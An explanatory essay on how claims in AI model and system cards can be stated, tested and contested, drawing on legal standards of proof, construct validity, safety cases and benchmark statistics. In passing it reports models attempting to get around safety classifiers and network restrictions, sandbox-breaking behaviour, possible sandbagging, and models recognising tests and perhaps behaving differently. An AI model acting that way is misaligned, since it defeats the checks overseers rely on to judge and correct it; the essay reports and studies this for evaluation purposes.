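# Evidence standards for capability and safety claims in AI model cards and system cards

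## What model cards and system cards claim, and who can contest it

A model card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer and also covers safeguards, tests for dangerous abilities and the developer's reasons for releasing the model. People in the field often call either one a "card". Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, publish cards with their major releases. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. Outside testers sometimes contribute, but none has the power of an opposing party in court to demand the underlying records and contest the conclusion before anyone acts on it.

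### From two pages to two hundred

The model card format comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell, Wu and seven colleagues. Eight of the nine worked at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. They were concerned about software that failed some people more often than others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Such faults were discovered only after release. Mitchell and colleagues proposed a record of one to two pages in nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups of people and the conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and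 recommendations. Most of all, they wanted developers to break down test results by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and sex. Their worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" asked developers to name themselves on the card, partly so that readers could infer possible conflicts of interest. But it did not require them to reveal proprietary training techniques, and it conceded that they might be unable to fill in the section on training data.

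The model card format was designed for models such as smile detectors, and none of its nine sections covers whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. *EvalCards* (2025) lists the lack of a dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments among the format's gaps, although the template does include ethical considerations.

System cards began with a different complaint, that a model rarely works alone. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, cites a February 2022 post by Meta. Meta observed that an image classifier may be used to flag harmful content in one system and to recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier gives an incomplete picture of either system. OpenAI told the agency that the document should also cover use policies, access controls and monitoring for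 abuse, because a system's effects depend on them too. Modern system cards also include an assessment of whether the safeguards are good enough, which readers naturally want to know once a developer has described them.

The terms "model card" and "system card" are still used loosely. The changelog to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction of "model card" to "system card" in one entry and refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card" in another. The documents have changed more in size than in name. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, runs to page 193, with chapters on weapons, hacking, and the model's behaviour and welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is a small website with its own change log. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, which covers all its models and appears on its own schedule. The system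 card for a new model explains how that model changes the latest Risk Report's assessment, so a reader may find a conclusion in one document and much of the reasoning for it in the other.

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for readers ranging from machine-learning practitioners to people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to pursue remedies. Customers now read cards to decide whether to buy access and what work to use the model for. Regulators read them too, and Anthropic's compliance framework lists California's disclosure law and the European Union's code of practice among the regimes it addresses. Investors have reason to look for signs of how well a model will sell and what could force its withdrawal. Researchers want numbers to compare, but *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models, starts from the premise that readers cannot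 reliably compare results across sources or trace an overall claim to its evidence. Many other people learn about cards only through the press.

NTIA noted that when developers disclose different things, a reader cannot tell whether a developer is hiding information or does not have it. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, while its card for Llama 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data and did not explain why it gave less detail.

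### Four kinds of claim

The simplest claim in a model or system card is a capability score. Anthropic first reported a score of 70.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on MMMU-Pro, a test whose questions combine text and images, and later changed it to 70.6%. When a score is this precise, someone can notice an error of a tenth of a point.

A rule-out claim is a statement that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability. For example, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 5 does not cross its "CB-2" threshold, the level at which a model could stand in for the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic based this on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5, which it had already placed below the threshold. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests, sometimes slightly better, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5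 was still the stronger model in this field. Any mistake in the judgment about Mythos 5 would therefore carry over to Opus 5.

When a developer cannot or chooses not to rule out a capability, it claims instead that its safeguards are sufficient. In its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI treated three models as "High" in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and wrote that it had put safeguards in place to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Anthropic explains that once the protections for a threshold are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed it, and that the company may then discuss the question in less detail.

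Claims about a model's conduct cover what it does when nobody has asked it for harm. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored inside the company. It also reported no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). This kind of evidence is less reliable when a model recognises a test, because it may then behave differently. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic conceded this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

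### Describing a model and judging it

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) distinguish descriptive claims, which report that a model scored X, from normative claims, which assert that the model is safe enough. They use this distinction to decide which research papers need stricter review. A claim counts as normative if a paper's authors use it to argue for a deployment decision, that a threshold has or has not been crossed, or that a safeguard is adequate. A benchmark score reported without any such conclusion is descriptive.

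The Opus 5 card's assessment of overall alignment risk as "very low" is a normative claim, and supporting it with the descriptive rate of "fewer than 0.01%" requires a judgment about how many attempts would be too many. A rate of 0.01% would mean a hundred attempts over a million completions, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the model could access when it made them.

Anthropic ran a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new cards on his blog, quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams' submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task impossible within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic kept the model's classification below CB-2. Mowshowitz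 agreed with the decision but objected that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed it.

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford argued that claims become harder to check as more comes to depend on them. They call this an "evidential inversion" because in most of machine learning, a more important empirical claim brings a stronger expectation that others can rerun the work.

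| Claim | Consequence | Reproducibility now |
|---|---|---|
| Score on an ordinary machine-learning test, such as ImageNet (image recognition) | Low to moderate | High: code, model weights and a fixed test set |
| Capability benchmark, such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Moderate | Moderate: prompts often public |
| Safety evaluation, such as a pass rate on HarmBench (harmful requests a model should refuse) | High | Low: a summary figure only |
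| Summary by a red team (testers who play the attacker), for instance on help with weapons | Very high | Minimal: prose without a protocol |
| Conclusion about systemic risk in a model card | Decisive for governance | Near zero: no traceable method |

Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, which they chose because they regard its disclosure as the most cooperative anyone can currently observe. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes published their own evaluations. But key sections of the risk assessment remained redacted, the capability results relied heavily on internal methods, and no third party could reproduce the findings that mattered for safety.

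The pattern is plausible, but the table's grades are judgements drawn from two published indexes of company transparency, not results from rerunning the tests. One row also fits poorly with the paper's own rule, because a HarmBench pass rate is only a number until somebody uses it to justify a release. Part of the inversion has an innocent cause, because a protocol for testing help with biological weapons is consequential and unpublishable for the same reason. The paper accepts that such material cannot be public, but argues that qualified reviewers could still see it in confidence, and that a developer who cannot allow even that should make a weaker claim. This seems right, since a good reason for secrecy does not strengthen the evidence a reader has. The paper's remedy, which starts with an inventory of each paper's safety claims, would bind authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning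 conference, but developers can publish cards without going through a conference.

### Two incentives

A developer gains from making a model look useful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and it lists the price per million tokens on the same page. A developer also gains from making a model look harmless, because a finding of danger brings restrictions that customers dislike. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its default limits on hacking-related requests for GPT-6.2. The company acknowledged that the new models were less useful than their predecessor even for permitted security work.

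In cybersecurity, the incentives to look capable and to look safe apply to the same ability. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark. That result appeals to companies defending their code, but it also suggests that the model could help attackers. A developer can serve both interests without lying by spending weeks on elicitation (the prompting, tools and repeated attempts that draw out what a model can do) for a benchmark that customers watch, and only a few days on a test it would rather the model failed.

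Developers' incentive to make their models look good doesn't prove that they gave in to it, and the 2026 cards contain a fair amount that they would presumably have preferred to leave out. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI declared that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released outside the company to do so, and thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave it credit for not dodging the point. Admissions that could hurt a developer deserve more belief than reassurances, but they don't reveal what else the developer knows. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi also expects developers to treat their thresholds loosely in both directions,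 explaining away a crossing that looks harmless and acting on a danger that technically falls short.

### What an opponent does

Courts often hear from interested parties, and they handle this partly by giving each one an adversary. In an American civil case, each side can use a procedure called discovery to compel the other to hand over relevant documents, including unfavorable ones. Each side's lawyers can question the other's witnesses under oath, so an expert who testifies that a risk is "low" has to explain how low it is and how he knows. Each side can also call its own experts, who may repeat the other side's test or run a better one. A judge or jury with no stake in the outcome then decides.

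Readers of a model card or system card have no equivalent of legal discovery, so they have no right to see the transcripts, the failed runs or the tests that the company ran but left out. They also can't cross-examine the developer. For example, thezvi can ask on a blog which score would have triggered the CB-2 threshold, but Anthropic can decline to answer and would lose only goodwill.

Some independent evidence is available for contesting developers' claims. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Anthropic had written in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development in a sustained way. In November it again held that its new model did not cross the corresponding threshold.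 thezvi disputed this, citing METR's estimate, published days earlier, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. The objection is reasonable but not conclusive, because METR's figure referred to a more advanced internal model.

The episode also shows how much rival evidence depends on the developer, since METR could test only what Anthropic gave it. Outsiders can contest capability scores fairly well, because anyone can rerun a public benchmark once a model is on sale. To contest a claim that rules out a dangerous capability, they would need a version without safeguards, such as the "helpful-only" variant that Anthropic uses in some of its own tests, because the public version may refuse the dangerous task. They would also need it before release, because the claim is used to support the decision to release the model. There is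 also no neutral judge, as the company that makes the argument also rules on it.

### Burden and standard of proof

Two legal terms help identify what a card leaves open. The burden of proof determines who must produce evidence and who loses if it is insufficient. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be before a court accepts a claim. American law has several standards, ranked by strictness, and the usual ones are listed below.

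| Standard | What it demands | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The alleged facts, if true, would reasonably support the claim | Letting a civil complaint go forward |
| Probable cause | Reasonable grounds for belief | Arrests and search warrants |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely true than not | Most civil judgments |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Civil fraud in many states, commitment to a psychiatric hospital |
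| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | Criminal convictions |

Plausibility differs in kind from the other legal standards because a court applies it to allegations before anyone has offered proof. How much proof a standard requires depends on which mistake is worse. Criminal courts require so much because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. For a card, the possible mistakes are releasing a dangerous model and restricting a harmless one. The second also harms people, including biologists whose legitimate questions a classifier blocks. The comparison with courts is also imperfect because most trials concern past events, while a safety claim concerns what strangers will do with a model later.

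Developers already assign the burden of proof, mostly without saying so. Anthropic's lower biological threshold, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model crosses this threshold, and treated Opus 5 as though it did, so doubt counted against the model. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model was below CB-2. This resolved the doubt in the model's favour, although the company kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Anthropic may have good reasons for the difference, but they would depend on how harmful each mistake would be, which test scores cannot establish.

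The standard is even harder to find. In a September 2026 post about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that "we believe" the model's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release. A company could write that sentence whether it thought the safeguards were slightly more likely than not to hold or was nearly certain they would.

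## Stating a claim so that evidence can bear on it

Evidence supports a claim only if different evidence could have counted against it, so anyone writing a card first needs to state a claim that could turn out to be false. No test result could contradict OpenAI's statement that "we believe" GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, because the statement does not specify what level of risk would be too high.

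In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues counted 74 claims in the system card that OpenAI published in August 2025. They then inferred 22 unstated requirements that the claims seemed meant to satisfy. A single claim supported the requirement that "GPT-5 shall be fair". Another requirement was to continue research into users' emotional dependence on the model. That is a plan, so no measurement of GPT-5 could show that the model had failed to meet it. The researchers also had to supply their own definitions of "safeguard" and "violent attack".

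### The parts of a testable claim

A testable claim first specifies the exact model version. Vishwarupe and colleagues list five things a developer may have tested: a checkpoint (saved copy) from training, a checkpoint representative of the launched model, a copy with its refusals relaxed, a stand-in for the deployed system, or the production system itself. Testing the copy with relaxed refusals gives better evidence of what the model knows, while testing the production system gives better evidence of what a customer can get out of it, so a claim about one does not carry over to the other.

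A claim should also specify the user and the setting, including the user's training, the tools and the time available. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template by treating every measurement as finding the amount of a concept in a population of instances. "The model refuses 94% of harmful requests" gives an amount and a concept but leaves out the population. Refusing 94% of a public list of crude requests is a much weaker result than refusing 94% of requests from professional attackers.

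A claim should name a harm or ability that an observer could recognise. "Helps with cyberattacks" is too vague, because it covers both explaining a well-known software flaw and breaking into a defended network unaided.

The GPT-5 card's weakest point was its choice of comparison. At least six of the requirements that Khuu and colleagues inferred compare GPT-5 only with earlier models, including those on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). A model can improve on its predecessor and still perform badly. Such comparisons can also hide a gradual increase in dangerous abilities, since each release may add only a little to the last. For these abilities, what a person could do without any model is usually a better baseline. Whatever the baseline, both measurements have to capture the same thing, and Chouldechova and colleagues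 (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that running the same procedure twice does not guarantee this. If only one model saw the test prompts in training, the same test would measure that model's memory but the other model's caution.

The threshold is the value at which the claim stops being true, and the developer needs to justify it. The confidence is how sure the developer is that the model falls on the stated side of the threshold. A confidence interval, the range of values that are plausible given chance variation, reflects only part of the developer's uncertainty. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the elicitation, the scoring rule, the sampling and the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and how). Changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model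 stays the same. A developer therefore has to state its confidence in the test separately from the interval around the score.

### Falsification conditions

The last part is the falsification condition, a result stated in advance that would make the developer withdraw the claim. It specifies what observation would count as reaching the threshold where danger begins, and it commits the developer to act on that observation. Zvi Mowshowitz objected, in effect, that outsiders had no such condition by which to judge Anthropic's biology exercise.

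The developer has to state in advance what result would count against its claim, because an unwelcome result can always be explained another way. This is the Duhem-Quine thesis in philosophy of science: no experiment tests a hypothesis alone, so a scientist can blame a failed prediction on any of the assumptions behind it. A developer whose model does alarmingly well can say that the graders were generous or the task unrealistic. It may be right, but if it would have accepted the same graders and task had the model done badly, no result could have counted against its claim that the model is safe.

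The test must also be capable of producing the damning result, and Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, shows how to calculate this. Let q₁ be the probability that one attempt draws harm from a dangerous model, and q₀ the same probability for a model whose risk is acceptable. If n independent attempts find nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous change by a factor of

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

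Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1 / 0.9). If the campaign would succeed 90% of the time against both, either result leaves those odds unchanged, however skilled the attackers are.

Rare harms are hard to rule out with a small test. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench test, only multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.77. A developer could promise to withdraw its claim after "any harmful answer in 520 prompts", which would sound strict, but the dangerous model would pass about 59% of the time. These rates are illustrative, and the real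 ones are mostly unknown. But a developer that writes down its best guesses can work out beforehand whether a test is worth running.

### Whether the test measures the thing named

A claim can have all seven parts and still rest on the wrong test. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what the claim names. The idea comes from psychology and education, where researchers want to measure abilities they can't observe directly.

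*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reduces the matter to three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match? The guide is based on *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes a criterion that someone can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in an algebra textbook, from an abstract construct, such as mathematical reasoning. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

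Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA as their main example. It is a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Developers have used GPQA scores as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning". A high score comes close to showing that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those sciences, but the questions must also cover the subjects fairly (content validity) and the result must hold up on other question sets (external validity). To claim that the model answers scientific questions in general, a developer also needs to show that GPQA scores predict performance elsewhere, such as on real graduate examinations (criterion validity). Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA.

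A claim about "reasoning" needs much more evidence. The test would have to cover the main components of reasoning, and its scores would have to correlate with those of other reasoning tests. It would also have to separate reasoning from recall. This is the most obvious weakness, because a model can choose the right answer either by remembering the chemistry or by working it out. GPQA's designers compared experts with non-experts who could use Google, which partly separates expertise from facts that anyone can look up but doesn't establish that a high-scoring model reasoned its way to the answers. The score is still good evidence for the narrower claim. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

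Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, wants researchers to place an ability in a nomological network before they write any questions. This network is a map of how the ability relates to other abilities and to observable tasks. In the leading map of human abilities, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, reasoning correlates with working memory. It is also a composite of narrower tasks such as continuing a sequence, solving a syllogism and planning several steps ahead, so no single task can represent it. Psychologists drew this map for humans, and Freiesleben concedes that reasoning may relate differently to other abilities in a language model. Freiesleben would still begin with the human map because readers understand the word "reasoning" in its human sense.

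Most capability claims can be fixed more simply, by dropping the word "reasoning," for example, and reporting the GPQA score. This seldom works for safety claims. A model's score on virology questions matters to people outside the field only as a sign of whether someone could use the model to make a weapon. No one is allowed to test that directly, so a safety claim nearly always depends on a proxy and on an argument that the proxy is a fair one.

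### Claim inventories

A long card can contain dozens of claims in different chapters, each with its own proxies. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that card authors list every safety claim in an inventory. Each entry gives the claim's scope, the material needed to check it, who may see that material and what remains uncertain. The scope covers the version tested, the test environment, the other components running (such as filters or human reviewers) and known differences between the test and real use. The inventory has three levels of access: public, confidential review and no outside access. If outsiders cannot see the material behind a claim, the claim may stay in the text as background, but card authors may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

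One example of a testable claim concerns an invented model, Frontier-7B. The main claim is that the model stays below a "medium uplift" threshold on 2,400 weapons-related prompts. The scope statement discloses that the testers relaxed the model's refusals, worked offline and gave it no tools. A fictional review panel accepts the claim within that scope, but notes that the automated judge disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample and that the comparison with the threshold does not account for this error. Another entry says that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%. Because the entry includes the figures, readers can see that the wording is a mistake and the rate rose.

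The invented inventory also lacks an entry for the result that would make the authors withdraw a claim, and a card writer who borrows the format should add one. The main claim is also about the model's answers to prompts, whereas "uplift" is an effect on people.

An inventory helps only if it is complete. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on models that recognise tests, raises the possibility that developers will audit the claims they don't mind restricting and skip the awkward ones. Its partial remedy is a registry showing readers which claims were audited.

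### Safety cases

An inventory lists claims one at a time, while a safety case joins them into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and aviation, carmaking and other industries later adopted it too. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims branching out below it, and the evidence at the bottom, along with an explanation of why each item supports the claim above it.

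AI companies have adopted the term "safety case", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that the field uses the name without much of the method. They criticize the research that those frameworks draw on more than the safety cases that companies have written.

Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases, which tend to be made at release and to rest on the developer having tested the model and found nothing seriously wrong. Aerospace engineers base their judgment that an aircraft is safe on design decisions made over years, with testing as one step among many. A proper safety case would begin before training, with questions such as whether to filter weapons-related material out of the data, and would continue until the developer retires the model.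 Feakins and colleagues also criticize how the cases are constructed. One published template places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

Feakins and colleagues call the worst kind of safety case "paper safety", meaning that it exists to rubber-stamp a decision. They draw on the official review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly argues that AI safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort what their writers believe, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case involves collecting evidence of risk throughout development. This answers his point about evidence but not his point about distorted beliefs, because writers who must conclude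 that a system is safe have a reason to prefer favourable evidence, however early they start collecting it.

The sample safety case has the top-level goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". This goal branches into weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims), and then into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The tree makes missing evidence easy to spot. But in the accompanying example on weapons, the developer cannot fully clean the training data, so it trains the model to refuse, adds further safety training and then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The example gives no numerical threshold for rejecting that risk. A safety case needs testable claims where its branches meet, and the tree structure alone does not provide them.

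### A worked example

The claim "the model does not meaningfully help novices create biological threats" leaves "meaningfully", "help", "novices" and "threats" undefined. Readers could disagree about each term, and the developer could settle each dispute afterwards in its own favour. The version below specifies every part of the claim, using invented figures.

| Part | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model version | Model X, launch checkpoint, with refusals relaxed and outside filters switched off |
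| User and setting | Adults with no laboratory training since school, working alone for eight weeks in a supervised laboratory with web access |
| Ability | Finishing a fixed set of harmless laboratory tasks that specialists chose to match the difficulty of producing a known pathogen |
| Comparison | Similar people with the same time, laboratory and web access, but no AI model |
| Threshold | A rise of 10 percentage points in the share who finish |
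| Confidence | The 95% confidence interval for the rise lies wholly below 10 points; specialists separately state how far they trust the harmless tasks as a stand-in |
| Falsification condition | The developer withdraws the claim and adds safeguards if the interval reaches 10 points, in this trial or in a repeat by a qualified outside team |

The new claim is much narrower than the old one because it leaves out experts, teams, new pathogens and the problem of obtaining materials. It also makes the choice of ten points explicit. An uplift trial cannot settle that choice, so the developer would have to defend it by estimating how many people might try and how much harm one success could do.

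| Observation | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| 24 of 200 people finish with the model and 20 of 200 without it | Supports it: the rise is 2 points, and the interval stops at about 8 |
| An outside team repeats the trial with its own prompting methods and gets a similar result | Supports it further |
| 6 of 50 finish with the model and 5 of 50 without it | Leaves it unproven: the rise is again 2 points, but the interval runs to about 14, so the developer must withdraw the claim |
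| Logs show that most participants hardly used the model | Weakens it: the trial barely tested the model's help |
| A new harness lets the model correct mistakes from photographs of an experiment | Weakens it: attackers may get better help than the participants did |
| The model's written reasoning shows that it suspected a test | Weakens it: the model may have held back |
| 60 of 200 finish with the model and 20 of 200 without it | Refutes it: the whole interval lies above 10 points |
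| The public version refuses nearly every question about pathogens | No bearing: the claim concerns the model without its safeguards |

A confirmed case of a novice who made a pathogen with the model's help would not strictly refute a claim about a ten-point difference between groups, because a few people complete the task without any model. Any sensible developer would still reopen the question, and should add such a case to its falsification condition.

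### The objection from immature science

A developer might object that nobody can measure these things well enough yet, and that a ten-point threshold makes a guess look like a measurement. This objection has some support. The review of 52 studies behind *Evaluation Cards* found that researchers use "evaluation" to mean anything from a narrow measurement protocol to an assessment of systemic risk. The review left out tests of AI agents, for which good practice has only begun to emerge. It also cites CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, which warns that evaluation should rarely be seen as a solved problem.

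The usual answer to immature science is to make narrower claims. Salaudeen and colleagues note that psychologists have worked on intelligence tests for more than a century and are still improving them. An imperfect test can still support a modest conclusion. Vague wording doesn't remove the uncertainty. A developer with poor tests claims far more by writing "does not meaningfully help" than by reporting a two-point rise among 200 people.

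That answer seems sufficient for capability claims. It works less well for safety claims, because the developer releases the whole model to everyone at once, and no list of narrow findings establishes that it is "fit for release". If the card ends with the list, readers will draw that conclusion themselves, and the developer will benefit from their reassurance without having made the claim. A developer can also choose the users, tasks and threshold after seeing which combination passed. And for sufficiently rare harms, a narrow claim may be true but useless. Kaur calculates that if the harm rate that counts as dangerous is below about one in 70,000, and the acceptable rate is half that, a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot even halve the odds that the model is dangerous.

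The developer should report the narrow findings and then state the release decision separately as a judgement, with its reasons for going beyond the findings and the events that would reverse the decision. Immature science is a fair excuse for wide intervals and for thresholds that later change, but not for omitting those events, because a developer can list them before the science is settled.

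## Evidence for a capability score

A capability score is the easiest claim in a card to state precisely, and developers often state it more precisely than their evidence allows. Anthropic fixed a real mistake when it corrected Claude Opus 4.6's MMMU-Pro score by a tenth of a point, but a test would need about 800,000 questions to measure a score near 70% that precisely. Error from chance is the easiest kind to calculate, but the software that runs the test, faulty questions, the scoring rule and the choice of which result to publish can all change a score much more.

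### Sampling error

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those its designers could have asked, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for language models. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a score of 70% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points, so the interval is about plus or minus 9 points. On 500 questions it is about plus or minus 4. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

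The standard error formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model it released in September 2026, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The formula gives a perfect score a standard error of zero, however short the test, but a model that answers all of 100 questions correctly could still have a true success rate of 97%.

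Whether the choice of questions matters depends on the claim. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which benchmark reports often confuse. As ExecutiveGov summarises them, benchmark accuracy is performance on one fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If a developer claims only that its model answered 350 of a particular 500 questions correctly, the choice of questions adds no sampling error, but few readers care about those 500 questions for their own sake.

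Scores also vary because language models usually pick each word partly by chance. *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for these calculations, notes that one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this error. Miller advises against lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls the randomness, because that changes the model's behaviour and can make the score less accurate.

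### Comparing two models

Suppose model A scores 72% and model B scores 69%, each on 500 questions. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(2.01² + 2.07²) ≈ 2.9 points

The 95% interval on A's three-point lead is about plus or minus 5.7 points. It runs from B leading by 2.7 points to A leading by 8.7, so these scores do not show that A is better.

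A developer can often do better by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. If A alone is right on b questions and B alone is right on c, the standard error of the gap becomes

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose A alone is right on 60 of the 500 questions and B alone on 45. The interval around A's 3-point lead narrows to about plus or minus 4 points, which still includes a tie. If A alone is right on 30 and B alone on 15, the interval narrows to about plus or minus 2.6 points, and the lead is larger than chance would readily explain. The published scores are 72% and 69% in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from the scores alone which case applies.

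Pairing helps more when the models tend to get the same questions wrong. If their results have a correlation of 0.5 and similar standard errors, pairing halves the variance of the gap between their scores. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.) *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang in which pairing made a comparison several times more powerful. Pairing requires no extra testing when a developer has tested both models itself. It is impossible when the developer copies a rival's score from the rival's card, unless the rival has also published its answers to each question.

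Related questions have the opposite effect. The reading test DROP asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of them wrong together. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, so its 2,500 questions contain much less information than 2,500 separate problems would. A clustered standard error corrects for this by accounting for how much scores within a group rise and fall together. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP and 1.88 times on MGSM. If clustering widened the 2.6-point interval above by the same factor as on MGSM, the interval would be almost 5 points either way and A's lead would no longer be distinguishable from chance.

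Launch tables compare many models at once, which creates a further problem. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's methods to this case. Six models make 15 possible pairs. If all six were equally good and the 15 comparisons were independent, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false winner more than half the time. The comparisons in a real table are not independent, so the exact figure would differ, but a developer who picks the most flattering pair should correct for having had 15 to choose from.

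Even published error bars may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

### The harness

A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. In September 2026, the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark because the testers used different harnesses.

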